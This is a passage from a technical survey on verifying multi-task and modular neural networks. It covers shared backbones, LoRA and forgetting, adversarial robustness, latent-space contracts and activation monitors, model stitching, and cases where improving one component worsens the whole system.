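The gate stays between 0.05 and 0.95, so neither kind of feature can disappear. The network processes 32.6 images a second, just above the 30 that Wang and colleagues set as the minimum for real-time use. Under the composition rule, such an adapter is part of the head because no other head uses its output. It changes how the head uses R, but a change to the backbone still affects every task.

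A more drastic remedy is to split the tasks among several networks. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, grouped cooperating tasks together and kept competing ones apart. This could be more accurate and take less computing time than either one large network or a separate network for every task. Grouping also helps with verification, since retraining one network can't affect the tasks in another.

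To merge large language models, developers fine-tune several copies of a base model, each for its own task, and combine their weights into one model. The copies' changes to the weights can interfere with each other. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) measures interference at each weight as the variance of the copies' rescaled changes from the base model. If two copies have rescaled changes of 0.3 and −0.3 at a weight, the changes cancel and the interference is 0.09. If both changes are 0.3, the interference is zero.

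It is also zero if both copies have made the same harmful change, so a low value is not evidence that any task still works. Other researchers measure the effect on the tasks directly. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a matrix whose entries show which tasks gain or lose from being combined. It reports that merged models keep their skills most consistently when the original models are of similar size and the tasks are related. *Model Merging* (2026) acknowledges that interference in merging has no established formal definition.

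The composition rule doesn't cover merging. Even if we prove that two backbones each satisfy R, a backbone with their averaged weights may not, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. A merged backbone therefore needs the same checks as a retrained one.

### Frozen backbones, adapters and separate networks

Freezing the backbone's weights is the simplest way to keep the evidence for existing tasks valid. The premise ⟨A, B, R⟩ then stays true, and a new head H3 needs only a proof of ⟨R, H3, G3⟩. If R is too loose for the new head, the engineer can try to prove a tighter condition R′ for the same backbone. The old heads' proofs still apply, because every value that satisfies R′ also satisfies R.

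Freezing the backbone B limits what a new head can learn. If B(x) = B(x′) for two images x and x′, every head has to give the same answer for both. A backbone trained to find vehicles and lanes might discard the difference between a red and a green traffic light, and no head could then recover it.

Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, measured both sides of this trade-off by training BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors, on four tasks in a row, including detecting paraphrases and classifying sentiment. Forgetting is the drop in a task's accuracy after training on later tasks. Pandey compared retraining all the weights with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and adds the product of two much thinner trained matrices to some of them.

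Over five runs, average forgetting was 19.9 percentage points with full retraining and 0.6 with LoRA. But full retraining had the higher final average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, because it learned the tasks better initially. A third method, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, reached 67.0% with 15.5 points of forgetting. Of the three, LoRA is the best choice when the behaviour of existing tasks must be preserved, and the third method is best when the choice depends on final accuracy.

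A smaller comparison suggests that freezing weights matters more than the shape of LoRA's matrices. Forgetting was 14.8 points with 86.5% of the weights frozen, 5.2 with 95.1% frozen, and 3.1 with all 12 layers frozen. Forgetting didn't reach zero because the tasks still shared some of the trainable weights. When Pandey extended the LoRA experiment to six tasks, the average forgetting of only 5.6 points hid a drop of about 36 points in accuracy at detecting paraphrases.

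Later results differ on how much of the benefit comes from LoRA. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five similar methods in 12 settings covering mathematics, coding and images. LoRA caused the least forgetting in nine settings but the most in one. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) attributes part of LoRA's apparent advantage to the choice of learning rate, the size of each training step. With a suitable rate, full retraining of GPT-2, an older language model, could produce better learning and less forgetting than LoRA.

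These measurements cannot replace a proof. LoRA trained only about 296,000 parameters in Pandey's main setting, but the product of its two matrices can change every entry of a weight matrix. If all the tasks use the adapted backbone, the engineer has to check ⟨A, B′, R⟩ again, as after full retraining.

There are two ways to add or change a task without re-proving the others. An adapter placed after the frozen backbone belongs to one head, so only that head needs a new proof. Alternatively, each task can have its own set of LoRA matrices inside the backbone. Adding a task then leaves the old tasks' functions unchanged, but the computer has to run the modified layers once for each task, which loses much of the compute saved by sharing. With fully separate networks, a change to one never requires a new proof for another, but this option uses the most compute and memory.

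Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, compromised between freezing weights and changing them freely. For each existing task, their program computes an interval for every weight, such as 0.2 to 0.3. The task's performance stays above a chosen level as long as all the weights lie in their intervals. After an update, the program moves each weight back into the intervals that all the tasks allow. The method works with any training data and training method.

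The intervals tend to be narrow in the early layers, because the program's bounds become looser as they pass through the network. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that the early layers of a deep network can be effectively frozen. In their test on CIFAR-10 images, they retrained only the last layer after the first task. The guarantee also concerns average performance, which they estimate from a sample, so it can't serve as a premise that has to hold for every input.

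### Robustness against adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody altered slightly to make a network fail. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) argued in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* that training on more tasks makes a network harder to fool. They defined vulnerability as the largest change in error that a small alteration can cause. For very small alterations, vulnerability is proportional to the length of the error's gradient with respect to the input.

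Suppose M tasks have equal weight, and their gradients r1, …, rM are independent, average to zero and have the same expected squared length σ². Then

E‖(r1 + … + rM)/M‖² = σ²/M.

If the tasks are independent, their gradients partly cancel and vulnerability falls in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of tasks, so four tasks would halve it. If the gradients are perfectly correlated, they don't cancel and extra tasks don't help.

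This theorem covers attacks on the average error across all tasks. An attacker who only wants to hide a pedestrian can ignore the other tasks, so there is nothing to cancel. Mao and colleagues therefore also tested attacks on single tasks. Using 11 tasks on images of indoor scenes, they trained 110 networks, one for each pairing of a main task with an auxiliary task. On ordinary images, the auxiliary task improved the main one in 70 of the 110 networks. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels out of 255, it improved the main task in 90, and the average improvement over all 110 was about 10%.

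The effect depended heavily on the auxiliary task. Training a depth estimator to also label the parts of the scene reduced its error under attack by 59%, while training it to also predict shading increased that error by 8%. Even the helpful tasks fell far short of guaranteeing robustness. On street scenes, an attack cut a single-task network's score for labelling the parts of the scene from 48.6 to 10.2, and cut the score of a network that had also learned to reconstruct its input from 49.6 to 11.2.

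Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues tested the claim in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2022), using 935 networks trained on the same image collection. They confirmed it for attacks that limit the Euclidean size of the whole alteration, the kind they say the theorem covers. Auxiliary tasks gave no reliable protection against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, or against alterations larger than 4 brightness levels. Among the larger networks, 80% of the multi-task versions were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than their single-task counterparts.

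Ghamizi and colleagues also examined whether giving the tasks different weights helps. A standard attack increased the error of a scene-labelling network with a depth task by 86% when the weights were equal and by 52% when they were optimised for accuracy. This apparent protection disappeared under a stronger attack that adapts its steps to the network, which increased the error by 91% with equal weights and 92% with optimised weights. Mao and colleagues gave their auxiliary tasks small weights and used mostly standard attacks, so some of their gains might also disappear under a stronger attack.

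The larger study attributes the mixed results to differences in how vulnerable the individual tasks are. Adding a task can make the whole network easier to fool if that task is vulnerable, or harder to fool if it is robust. For each main task that Ghamizi and colleagues tested against the stronger attacks, at least one auxiliary task reduced its vulnerability. Engineers can therefore look for a helpful combination, but the number of tasks alone is not evidence that a network is safe.

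Sharing a backbone also makes failures more likely to coincide. In *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) varied how much of the network three tasks shared. With more sharing, an attack on one task carried over to the others more strongly, by a factor of 23 for attacks on scene labelling, 1.9 for depth and 3.1 for the direction of surfaces. This can happen because every head's guarantee in the composition rule depends on the backbone's output staying within R, so an alteration that pushes the output outside R removes the assumption behind all of them at once. Probability calculations therefore should not assume that the heads fail independently.

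A shared backbone can undermine monitors that compare the answers of different tasks. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) looks for attacks by checking whether an object detector and a network that outlines objects agree. If both relied on one backbone, a single alteration could mislead them in the same way, and the monitor would detect no disagreement.

The table compares the shared-backbone rule with the sequential rule, where N1 passes its output to N2.

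| | Networks in sequence | Heads on a shared backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | From ⟨A, N1, I⟩ and ⟨I, N2, G⟩, infer ⟨A, N2 ∘ N1, G⟩ | From ⟨A, B, R⟩, ⟨R, H1, G1⟩ and ⟨R, H2, G2⟩, infer G1 and G2 whenever A holds |
| What one faulty component affects | The final output, whichever stage is faulty | Every task if the backbone is faulty, one task if a head is faulty |
| What a change invalidates | The changed stage's premise, and with it the proof of G | For the backbone, ⟨A, B, R⟩ and the proofs of both guarantees; for a head, only its own premise and guarantee |

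## Contracts at a latent-space interface

The condition R on a backbone's output and the boxes that CoVeNN computes between the stages of a network are both contracts over activation vectors. Such a contract restricts the entries of a vector rather than physical quantities such as distance or speed. For example, it might require entry 17 to stay between −0.1 and 0.6. Anyone can check a claim about distance by measuring it, but entry 17 is whatever the weights of the earlier layers produce.

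Engineers accept contracts over late activations because these are much easier to reason about than pixels. A late layer may have a few hundred entries where the image has millions, so a verifier has far less to analyse. The entries also tend to reflect features that matter for the task, such as the curve of the road.

### A proof about the last layers

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* applied this idea to an Audi network that takes a camera image and outputs the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face there. The data came from one stretch of the A9, a German motorway, in different lanes and weather. A typical requirement is that the network never directs the car far to the left when the road bends to the right.

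Let N1 be the layers up to some late layer, and N2 the layers after it. The method has four steps:

1. People label images by whether the road bends to the right. A small network, the recogniser r, learns to predict this label from the activation vector h = N1(x).
2. A program runs the training images through N1 and builds a polyhedron S, a region with flat sides, that contains every resulting vector.
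3. A solver searches S for a vector h with r(h) = 1 and an unsafe output N2(h). If it proves that there is none, N2 is safe for every vector in S that the recogniser classifies as a right-hand bend.
4. On the road, a runtime monitor checks every image's vector and raises an alarm if it lies outside S.

The solver does not analyse N1, which makes up most of the network. This is sound because r and N2 receive the same vector. If some image produced a vector in S, a recogniser output of 1 and an unsafe result, that vector would be a counterexample for the solver to find.

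In the sequential rule, the intermediate condition I is "h lies in S and r(h) = 1", and the solver proves ⟨I, N2, G⟩. Nobody proves the other premise, that every image of a right-hand bend produces a vector satisfying I. The monitor checks whether h lies in S, but the condition r(h) = 1 depends on the assumption that a recogniser with no errors on its training images also makes none on other images.

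A region that provably contains N1's output for every combination of pixel values would again admit too many meaningless images. A region built from training images avoids most of these but may leave out some real images, so the proof needs the monitor.

Under these conditions, the researchers proved that the network never directs the car far to the left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove that it never directs the car straight ahead in such a bend, and they suspect that the network itself is the cause. The failed proof doesn't confirm this, because the solver's counterexample is an activation vector that no image may actually produce.

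### Why intervals were too coarse

The simplest polyhedron is a box, defined by the smallest and largest value of each neuron. The researchers found that boxes were often too large for a useful proof, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between each pair of neighbouring neurons. A GPU can compute these differences quickly enough for the monitor.

The small backbone from the previous two sections computes h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2 + 1, so h1 − h2 always lies between −1 and 1. Adding these two bounds to the box proves that head 2's output, h1 − h2 + 1, is never negative. They don't help with head 1, whose output is h1 + h2 − 1, because that proof needs a bound on h1 + h2. The order of the neurons in a real layer is arbitrary, so it is partly luck whether the differences between neighbours include the relation that a proof needs.

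### Errors by the recogniser

The researchers couldn't train a useful recogniser for some conditions. One for traffic in the adjacent lanes did hardly better than chance. Their explanation is that a network trained to output only a waypoint and a direction gradually discards all other information. If the late activations no longer contain information about adjacent traffic, no recogniser can detect that traffic from them, and no contract over them can refer to it.

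Even recognisers that work make mistakes. If a recogniser reports a bend where there is none, the proof covers an extra image, which is harmless. A missed bend is more serious because the proof leaves that image out. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a bend and the recogniser misses it. The requirement then holds with probability 1 − γ, provided the network's output was safe for all the training images of bends that the recogniser missed.

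This figure can overstate how reliable the guarantee is in rare situations, because γ is a share of all images. Suppose 2% of images show a right-hand bend and the recogniser misses a quarter of them. Then γ is 0.5% and the guarantee holds with probability 99.5%, but the proof applies to only 75% of the images that show a bend. An engineer should therefore also report the share of bend images that the recogniser misses.

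### Monitors on activations

Later work concentrated on the monitor. The network's own confidence is not a reliable substitute, because it can be high even on inputs unlike the training data. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network classified about 4,000 of them as some digit with a probability of at least 95%.

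A box used as a monitor can miss an unusual vector, a weakness that mirrors its weakness in proofs, because every entry can lie within its interval even when the combination is unlike anything in the training data. One remedy is to sort the training vectors into clusters and draw a separate box around each. Another is to record only which neurons are on, and to raise an alarm if a new pattern differs from every recorded pattern in more than a set number of neurons.

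False alarms were a practical problem. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) tested monitors on a laboratory race track, with a network that computes waypoints from images. The best ordinary monitor raised an alarm for 0.62% of normal images. At ten images a second, that is one false alarm every 16 seconds on average. Small changes in the light during the day pushed some vectors out of the recorded region.

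Cheng therefore enlarged the region. For each training image, a verifier computed bounds on the vectors that small changes to the input could produce, and the monitor accepted everything within those bounds. False alarms fell to 0.125%, or one every 80 seconds, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. Some other monitors raised no false alarms, but they rarely raised justified ones. A larger region also makes the safety proof harder, since the solver has to cover every vector in it.

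An unfamiliar image can lead to a vector inside S, and so raise no alarm, if it differs from the training images only in ways that N1 ignores. The proof about N2 still holds, because it covers every vector in S. The recogniser is the weak point, since it may miss a bend in a kind of image that nobody labelled. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks a rigorous method for designing and validating monitors. They criticise their own experiment for using only clothing as unfamiliar input.

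### Rules mined from activations

The Audi method starts with a condition that people chose. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Prophecy, a tool that instead searches the activations for conditions that guarantee a given output. Prophecy records which neurons are on and off for many inputs and trains a decision tree to predict the output from these patterns. Each branch gives a candidate rule, such as "if neurons 3 and 8 are on and neuron 5 is off, the output is 'strong left turn'". A solver then tries to prove the rule for all inputs, not just the recorded ones.

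In a ReLU network, such a rule makes the solver's work easier by fixing some of the case distinctions in advance. Once proved, a rule about an inner layer can also serve as the intermediate condition in the sequential proof rule. Gopinath and colleagues applied Prophecy to a digit classifier and to the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, and used the rules partly to simplify proofs.

Prophecy's rules don't depend on a recogniser that could be wrong, but someone has to guess what each rule means by looking at what the inputs that match it have in common. A rule about neuron 8 also holds only for the weights that Prophecy analysed.

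### The same function in rotated coordinates

Retraining can make a latent-space contract false without changing the network's output on any image. Suppose a backbone B maps every image to a two-dimensional latent vector whose coordinates both lie between 0 and 1. The head outputs the first coordinate, so an image with the vector (1, 1) has output 1.

Now suppose that the developers retrain the network, and the new backbone produces the same vectors rotated by 45 degrees. This rotation turns (a, b) into

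((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2),

so (1, 1) becomes (0, 1.41). The retrained head outputs (h1 + h2)/√2, which is again 1 for this image and equals the old output for every other image too. In general, if Q is any rotation, the backbone Q ∘ B with the head H ∘ Q⁻¹ computes the same function as B with H. No test of the complete network can tell them apart.

But the contract "both coordinates lie in [0, 1]" is now false, because 1.41 exceeds 1. The old head, which outputs the first coordinate, gives 0 for this image instead of 1. A second task that still uses an old head fails without warning unless a monitor checks the contract.

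A correct contract for the new backbone does exist. It is the old square after rotation:

0 ≤ h1 + h2 ≤ 1.41 and 0 ≤ h2 − h1 ≤ 1.41.

But writing it down requires knowing the rotation, and training produces only a new set of weights. If the layer ends in a ReLU, this rotation is impossible because it would make some entries negative. Reordering or rescaling the neurons is still possible and causes the same problem.

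Real networks come close to this example. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained an autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space on handwritten digits several times, varying only random factors such as the starting weights. The latent spaces looked different, but the distances between the digits' vectors were about the same in all of them, as they would be after a rotation or reflection.

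### Training a new backbone to fit the old vectors

Companies that run image searches face a version of this problem whenever they update a network. They search a collection by comparing the query image's vector with a stored vector for each image. A new network's vectors can't be meaningfully compared with the stored ones, so the company has to reprocess the whole collection, which can contain billions of images.

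Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, proposed to keep the old head, with its weights frozen, and use it while training the new backbone B′. Training minimises

L(new head, B′) + λ L(old head, B′),

where each L is a classification error. In the rotation example, the second term would be large because the old head misreads the rotated vectors, so training would turn them back towards their old position.

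Shen and colleagues also define compatibility strictly. For every pair of images of the same person, the new vector of one image must be at least as close to the old vector of the other as the first image's old vector was. For images of different people, it must be at least as far away. Like refinement, this definition allows no exceptions. They consider it intractable to check every pair in a large collection, so they compare average search accuracy instead.

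They tested the method on face recognition, with an old network trained on half of the people in a data set and a new one trained on all of them. The table gives the share of searches that identify the right person when the system's false-identification rate is 1%.

| Network for the new photo | Network for the stored photos | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 59.3% |
| New, ordinary training | Old | 0.0% |
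| New, with a penalty on the distance to the old vectors | Old | 0.5% |
| New, backward-compatible training | Old | 67.2% |
| New, backward-compatible training | The same new network | 73.9% |
| New, ordinary training | The same new network | 76.9% |

The second row shows that an interface can break completely even when both networks share an architecture and half of their training data. Backward-compatible training gains almost 8 percentage points over the old system without reprocessing. A variant that also applies the old head's error to people that head was never trained on reaches 70.7%. But a company willing to reprocess its photos would do 3 points better with ordinary training.

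The method is also sensitive to design changes. Adding a ReLU to the new network's output cut accuracy against old vectors to 17.7%. When the old and new networks were trained with different loss functions, accuracy was 45.5%, below the 54.2% of the old network alone. Reduced accuracy has remained a problem, and *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) describes compatible networks as often weaker than independently trained ones.

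Backward-compatible training makes the new backbone B′ more likely to satisfy the old condition R, but ⟨A, B′, R⟩ still needs a proof.

### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching keeps the networks fixed and trains a small layer T to translate between them. If B′ is the first part of one network and H is the second part of another, the stitched network is H ∘ T ∘ B′. T is usually an affine function, T(h) = Wh + b. In the rotation example, T rotates every vector back by 45 degrees, so the old head works again.

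This fits the composition rules well, because T ∘ B′ takes the place of a retrained backbone. T is a single linear layer, so it adds little to the proof of ⟨A, T ∘ B′, R⟩.

However, a stitched network that works well is weak evidence that T recovers the old vectors. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) fed activations from a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another, and the stitched network could still be highly accurate. They suspect that T produces vectors that differ from those the receiving layer normally receives but happen to lead to similar answers. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) connected a network trained on everyday objects to late layers of one trained on faces. Accuracy fell by only 3% in relative terms, although always giving the most common answer would already have reached 88% of the face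 network's accuracy.

Two networks can rely on different features of an image and still stitch together well. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, attribute this to the usual test leaving out inputs that look different but have nearly the same vector in the first network. They generate such inputs, starting from random noise, and train T on them to match the second network's own outputs. After this training, the stitched network agrees much less with the second network if the second responds to differences that the first ignores.

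Training T can minimise either the error of the final answer or the distance between T(B′(x)) and the old vector B(x). Athanasiadis and colleagues consider the first objective too loose, because T can exploit quirks of the later layers, and the second too strict, because it penalises differences that do not affect the later layers' output. The second is safer for a contract, because under the first T may send vectors far outside R as long as the answers on the training images are right.

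Stitching on the final answer also tests only one task. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), it estimates how much usable information about that task is in the second network's vector but missing from the first's. So a stitch that works perfectly for finding vehicles is no evidence that a lane-line head could use the same vectors.

It is also possible to restrict T so that it does less damage. An orthogonal T, which can only rotate and reflect, keeps all distances between vectors. Its Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distance is 1, so a robustness bound that holds for B′ holds for T ∘ B′ as well. An unrestricted affine T can stretch some directions and weaken the bound. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning*, point out that a strictly orthogonal map can't adapt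 when the data differ from those the networks saw in training. They compromise by penalising

‖WWᵀ − I‖,

which is zero for an orthogonal W, mainly when it exceeds a chosen threshold λ. This lets T adapt slightly while roughly keeping the shape of the latent space.

Stitching takes little computing power when T is small, but every new pair of networks needs its own T and data to train it on. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) warns that poorly trained stitches can easily disrupt a network that uses them.

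### Describing inputs by their similarity to fixed examples

Rotating a latent space changes the coordinates but not the angles between vectors. Moschella and colleagues use this to build an interface that needs no translation layer. They choose a fixed list of inputs, called anchors, and replace each vector h by its relative representation:

(cos(h, a1), …, cos(h, aK)),

where aⱼ is the vector that the same network gives to anchor j, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

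In the rotation example, suppose two anchor images have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The image's vector, (1, 1), is at 45 degrees to both, so its relative representation is (0.71, 0.71). After the rotation, the anchors' vectors become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the image's vector becomes (0, 1.41). The angles are still 45 degrees, so the relative representation is unchanged, and a head that uses it needs no retraining.

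The coordinates now refer to something outside the network. "Coordinate 5 is at least 0.8" means that the network represents the input much as it represents anchor 5, which anyone can inspect. Similarity still depends on the network, though, and may change with retraining.

Moschella and colleagues tested the interface under a larger change by comparing about 20,000 words that appear in both FastText and Word2Vec, two published sets of word vectors trained on different texts. The average cosine similarity between a word's two vectors was 0.01 for the original vectors and 0.86 for relative representations with 300 anchors. Searching one set with a word's relative representation from the other usually returned the same word first. But a word's nearest neighbours in the two sets overlapped by less than 40% on average.

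The method can use paired anchors, such as the same product reviews in two languages, to connect networks that never processed the same data. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes connecting networks across random seeds, architectures, data sets and languages without training a translation layer.

A similarity of 0.86 is good enough for many searches but not for a proof with tight bounds. A verifier has to recheck the condition on the relative representation for each new backbone. The heads also have to learn from relative representations, so the method doesn't work for heads already trained on absolute ones. The cosine discards the length of a vector, so (2, 2) has the same relative representation as (1, 1). If a network encodes how far away something is in the length of its vectors, the heads lose that information.

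### Interfaces with named quantities

Each coordinate of a classifier's output layer has a fixed meaning because it corresponds to a labelled class. Ricci and colleagues (2026) therefore build their interface from these outputs, centred at the origin. Two networks trained independently on the same classes then have roughly the same direction for each class, without any training for compatibility.

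Adding classes still rotates the space. Going from C to C′ classes turns each old class's direction by an angle θ with

cos θ = √( (C − 1)/C × C′/(C′ − 1) ).

Going from two classes to three produces a rotation of 30 degrees. Unlike the rotation between two training runs, this one depends only on the number of classes, so a fixed matrix can undo it. Ricci and colleagues prove that the corrected vectors satisfy the compatibility conditions on average, under assumptions about how each class's vectors are distributed. To save storage, they keep only the largest entries of each vector, which would otherwise have one entry per class.

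An interface of named quantities takes this further. The perception component passes on a list of objects with positions and speeds, and the components behind it never receive a latent vector. Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, call such a boundary a symbolic seam. Each seam has

- declared types for what enters and leaves it,
- a numbered version of the rules that the data must satisfy,
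- a record of which rules it checked and on what evidence.

If a developer replaces one component and keeps its interfaces the same, they need to recheck only that component and its adjacent contracts. For a learned component, the declared type can include statistical properties, such as how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Schuler and colleagues list writing checkable contracts for random outputs as an open problem.

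*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail what such an interface has to specify. Besides the names of the object types, it needs units, coordinate systems, and how long each value is valid, how uncertain it is and what evidence supports it. It also needs a way to report "unknown", so that the planner doesn't treat a doubtful detection as a fact. The paper describes the contracts at these interfaces in assume-guarantee form.

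If the interface uses named quantities, their meaning survives retraining. The rotation problem disappears, and engineers can use perception contracts derived from the controller and the vehicle's physics. They usually still have to determine by measurement whether the reported distance is correct. A runtime check can reject a negative distance but not a plausible wrong one. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian missing from the list of objects. The planner may then reason correctly from the list but fail to account for the pedestrian.

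An object list omits any information it has no field for. Suppose two pedestrians stand motionless at the kerb, both 12 metres away, one watching the car and the other looking at a phone. Their latent vectors may differ, but their entries in the object list are identical, so a planner that receives only the list cannot slow down for one and not the other. The developers can add a field for attention, but only if they think of it beforehand and have labels to train it.

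Schuler and colleagues acknowledge that training a whole system together can perform better because it exploits connections that cross such boundaries. Neither they nor Zheng and colleagues measure how much a named interface reduces performance, and the effect probably depends on the task. Naming quantities can also preserve information. The Audi network's late layers had lost information about traffic in the adjacent lanes because its training did not require it. Training the network to output that information would have favored keeping it.

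## When a better component makes the system worse

Suppose a car has to start braking while an obstacle is still at least 45 metres away. Its controller applies the brakes when the estimated distance falls below 40 metres. The estimator always reports 0.8 times the true distance, so its estimate reaches 40 metres when the obstacle is 50 metres away, and the car brakes in time. The developers then install a new estimator that always reports 1.05 times the true distance. The error drops from 20% to 5%, but the car now starts braking at about 38 metres, which is too late.

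The car would be unsafe even with a perfect estimator, because it would start braking at 40 metres and needs at least 45. The threshold works only with an estimator that makes obstacles seem closer than they are. If an estimator reports k times the true distance, braking starts at 40/k metres, so the car is safe only if k is at most 40/45, or about 0.89. An estimator with k = 0.5 has an error of 50% and is still safe, though the car would brake at 80 metres. The usual measure of error is how far k is from 1, but safety here depends only on whether k is at most 40/45.

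The theorem that refining the parts refines the whole still holds. The controller assumes that the estimate is below 40 whenever the obstacle is closer than 45 metres. The old estimator guarantees this and the new one does not, so the theorem does not apply to the replacement.

A simpler contract, "the error is at most 20%", is too weak to prove the car safe with either estimator. Both estimators satisfy it, the new one with room to spare, but it also allows k = 1.2, and braking would then start at 33 metres. Attempting the proof would have revealed this weakness before the replacement.

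Here, non-monotonicity means that improving a learned component by its own measure can make the system worse. The term has two other meanings, neither of which describes the braking failure. In mathematics, a function is non-monotone if its output can fall when an input rises. Both components are monotone in this sense, because the estimate always rises with the true distance and a shorter estimate never delays the braking. In logic, reasoning is non-monotonic if new information can overturn a conclusion, as when someone assumes that a parked car is empty and then notices the driver. The braking failure doesn't overturn the old proof, which is still correct for the old estimator.

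### Components that compensate for each other's errors

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), an early study of this problem, tried to find out which of an image-captioning program's three components to improve. The program had captioned one photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The researchers paid online workers to correct one component's output by hand, ran the rest of the program on the corrected output, and had workers judge the captions.

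At first, 57.8% of the captions for 1,000 images were satisfactory. The share rose to 69.1% when workers corrected the objects in the detector's word list, but fell to 57.1% when they corrected the activities instead. Correcting both gave 68.0%, slightly less than correcting the objects alone.

A drop of 0.7 points could be chance, but individual images show how a correction can do harm. In a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed the computer from the list, the caption mentioned a person instead of a teddy bear, because the language model rated a teddy bear with glasses as unlikely. Nushi and colleagues call this non-monotonic error and explain that it can arise when developers tune one component to suppress an earlier one's mistakes, as with the braking threshold.

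Correcting all three components raised the share to 86.9%. The largest gain from a single component came from the ranker that picks the final caption, although the designers had expected the detector to matter most.

### When retraining the later components doesn't help

The braking car is easy to repair. With the new estimator and a threshold of 48 metres, it starts braking at 45.7 metres. If the later component is a network, developers can make a similar repair by retraining it on the new estimator's outputs. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that retraining is not always enough. They define a self-defeating improvement as a replacement that lowers a model's own test error but raises the error of at least one model that depends on it, even after developers retrain all the dependent models.

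They split the later model's error into three parts to explain how this can happen. Let v be the earlier model and w the later one, and let R(w, v) be the average error of w when it receives v's output. Let R\* be the lowest error that any method could achieve on w's task. Then

R(w, v) − R\* = [R(w₁, v) − R\*] + [R(w₂, v) − R(w₁, v)] + [R(w, v) − R(w₂, v)],

where w₁ is the best possible model that uses v's output, and w₂ is the best model of the type the developers have chosen. An improvement to v can increase any of the three brackets:

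- The first is the upstream error, which grows if v's output loses information that w needs. A network might get better at telling cats from dogs by giving all dogs nearly the same vector. A later model that identifies breeds then has less to work with, and no retraining can restore the missing information.
- The second is the downstream approximation error. The improved output may still contain everything w needs, but in a form that w can't use. For example, w might be able to separate two classes only with a straight line, while the new output requires a curve.
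- The third is the downstream estimation error. A suitable model of the chosen type exists, but training doesn't find it, for example because the new output calls for a more complicated model and there are too few examples.

If w depends on two earlier models, the upstream error also includes a compatibility error, because the best version of one model depends on the other. Suppose two pedestrian detectors never miss a pedestrian, but the first raises a false alarm on 20% of images and the second on a different 10%. A rule that requires both to report a pedestrian makes no mistakes. Now the developers replace the first detector with one that raises false alarms only on the same 10% of images as the second. This halves the first detector's error but raises the system's error from 0% to 10%. No rule that receives only the two answers can distinguish these false alarms from real pedestrians.

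Wu and colleagues attribute self-defeating improvements to entanglement, or hidden dependencies between the parts of a learned system. They quote Sculley and colleagues' summary in the 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*: "changing anything changes everything".

### An experiment with cars and pedestrians

Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians with two cameras mounted side by side. One network estimates each pixel's disparity, which is how far an object shifts between the left and right images. Nearby objects shift more, and an object's distance is a constant divided by its disparity. The system converts the disparities into a three-dimensional cloud of points, which separate networks then use to find cars and pedestrians.

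The old disparity network was trained to minimise error in distance, and the new one to minimise error in disparity. On test images, the average disparity error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. The researchers then trained the detectors on the new network's output. The table gives the average precision of two detector designs, a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed objects and false detections. The last column shows the score with perfect disparities.

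| Detector | Old disparity network | New disparity network | Perfect disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |
| Nearby pedestrians only in training, Point-RCNN | 30.5 | 34.2 | 55.2 |
| Nearby pedestrians only in training, Frustum PointNet | 44.1 | 46.1 | 62.2 |

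The car detectors probably got worse because of the upstream error. The new network is more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, and most cars in the images are far away. Its average accuracy still improved because nearby pixels dominate the average.

The pedestrian scores fell even though they count only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new network is better. The detectors also trained on distant pedestrians, whose points were now noisier, and this seems to have made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers removed distant pedestrians from the training data, the new disparity network improved both detectors, so the earlier drop was a downstream error.

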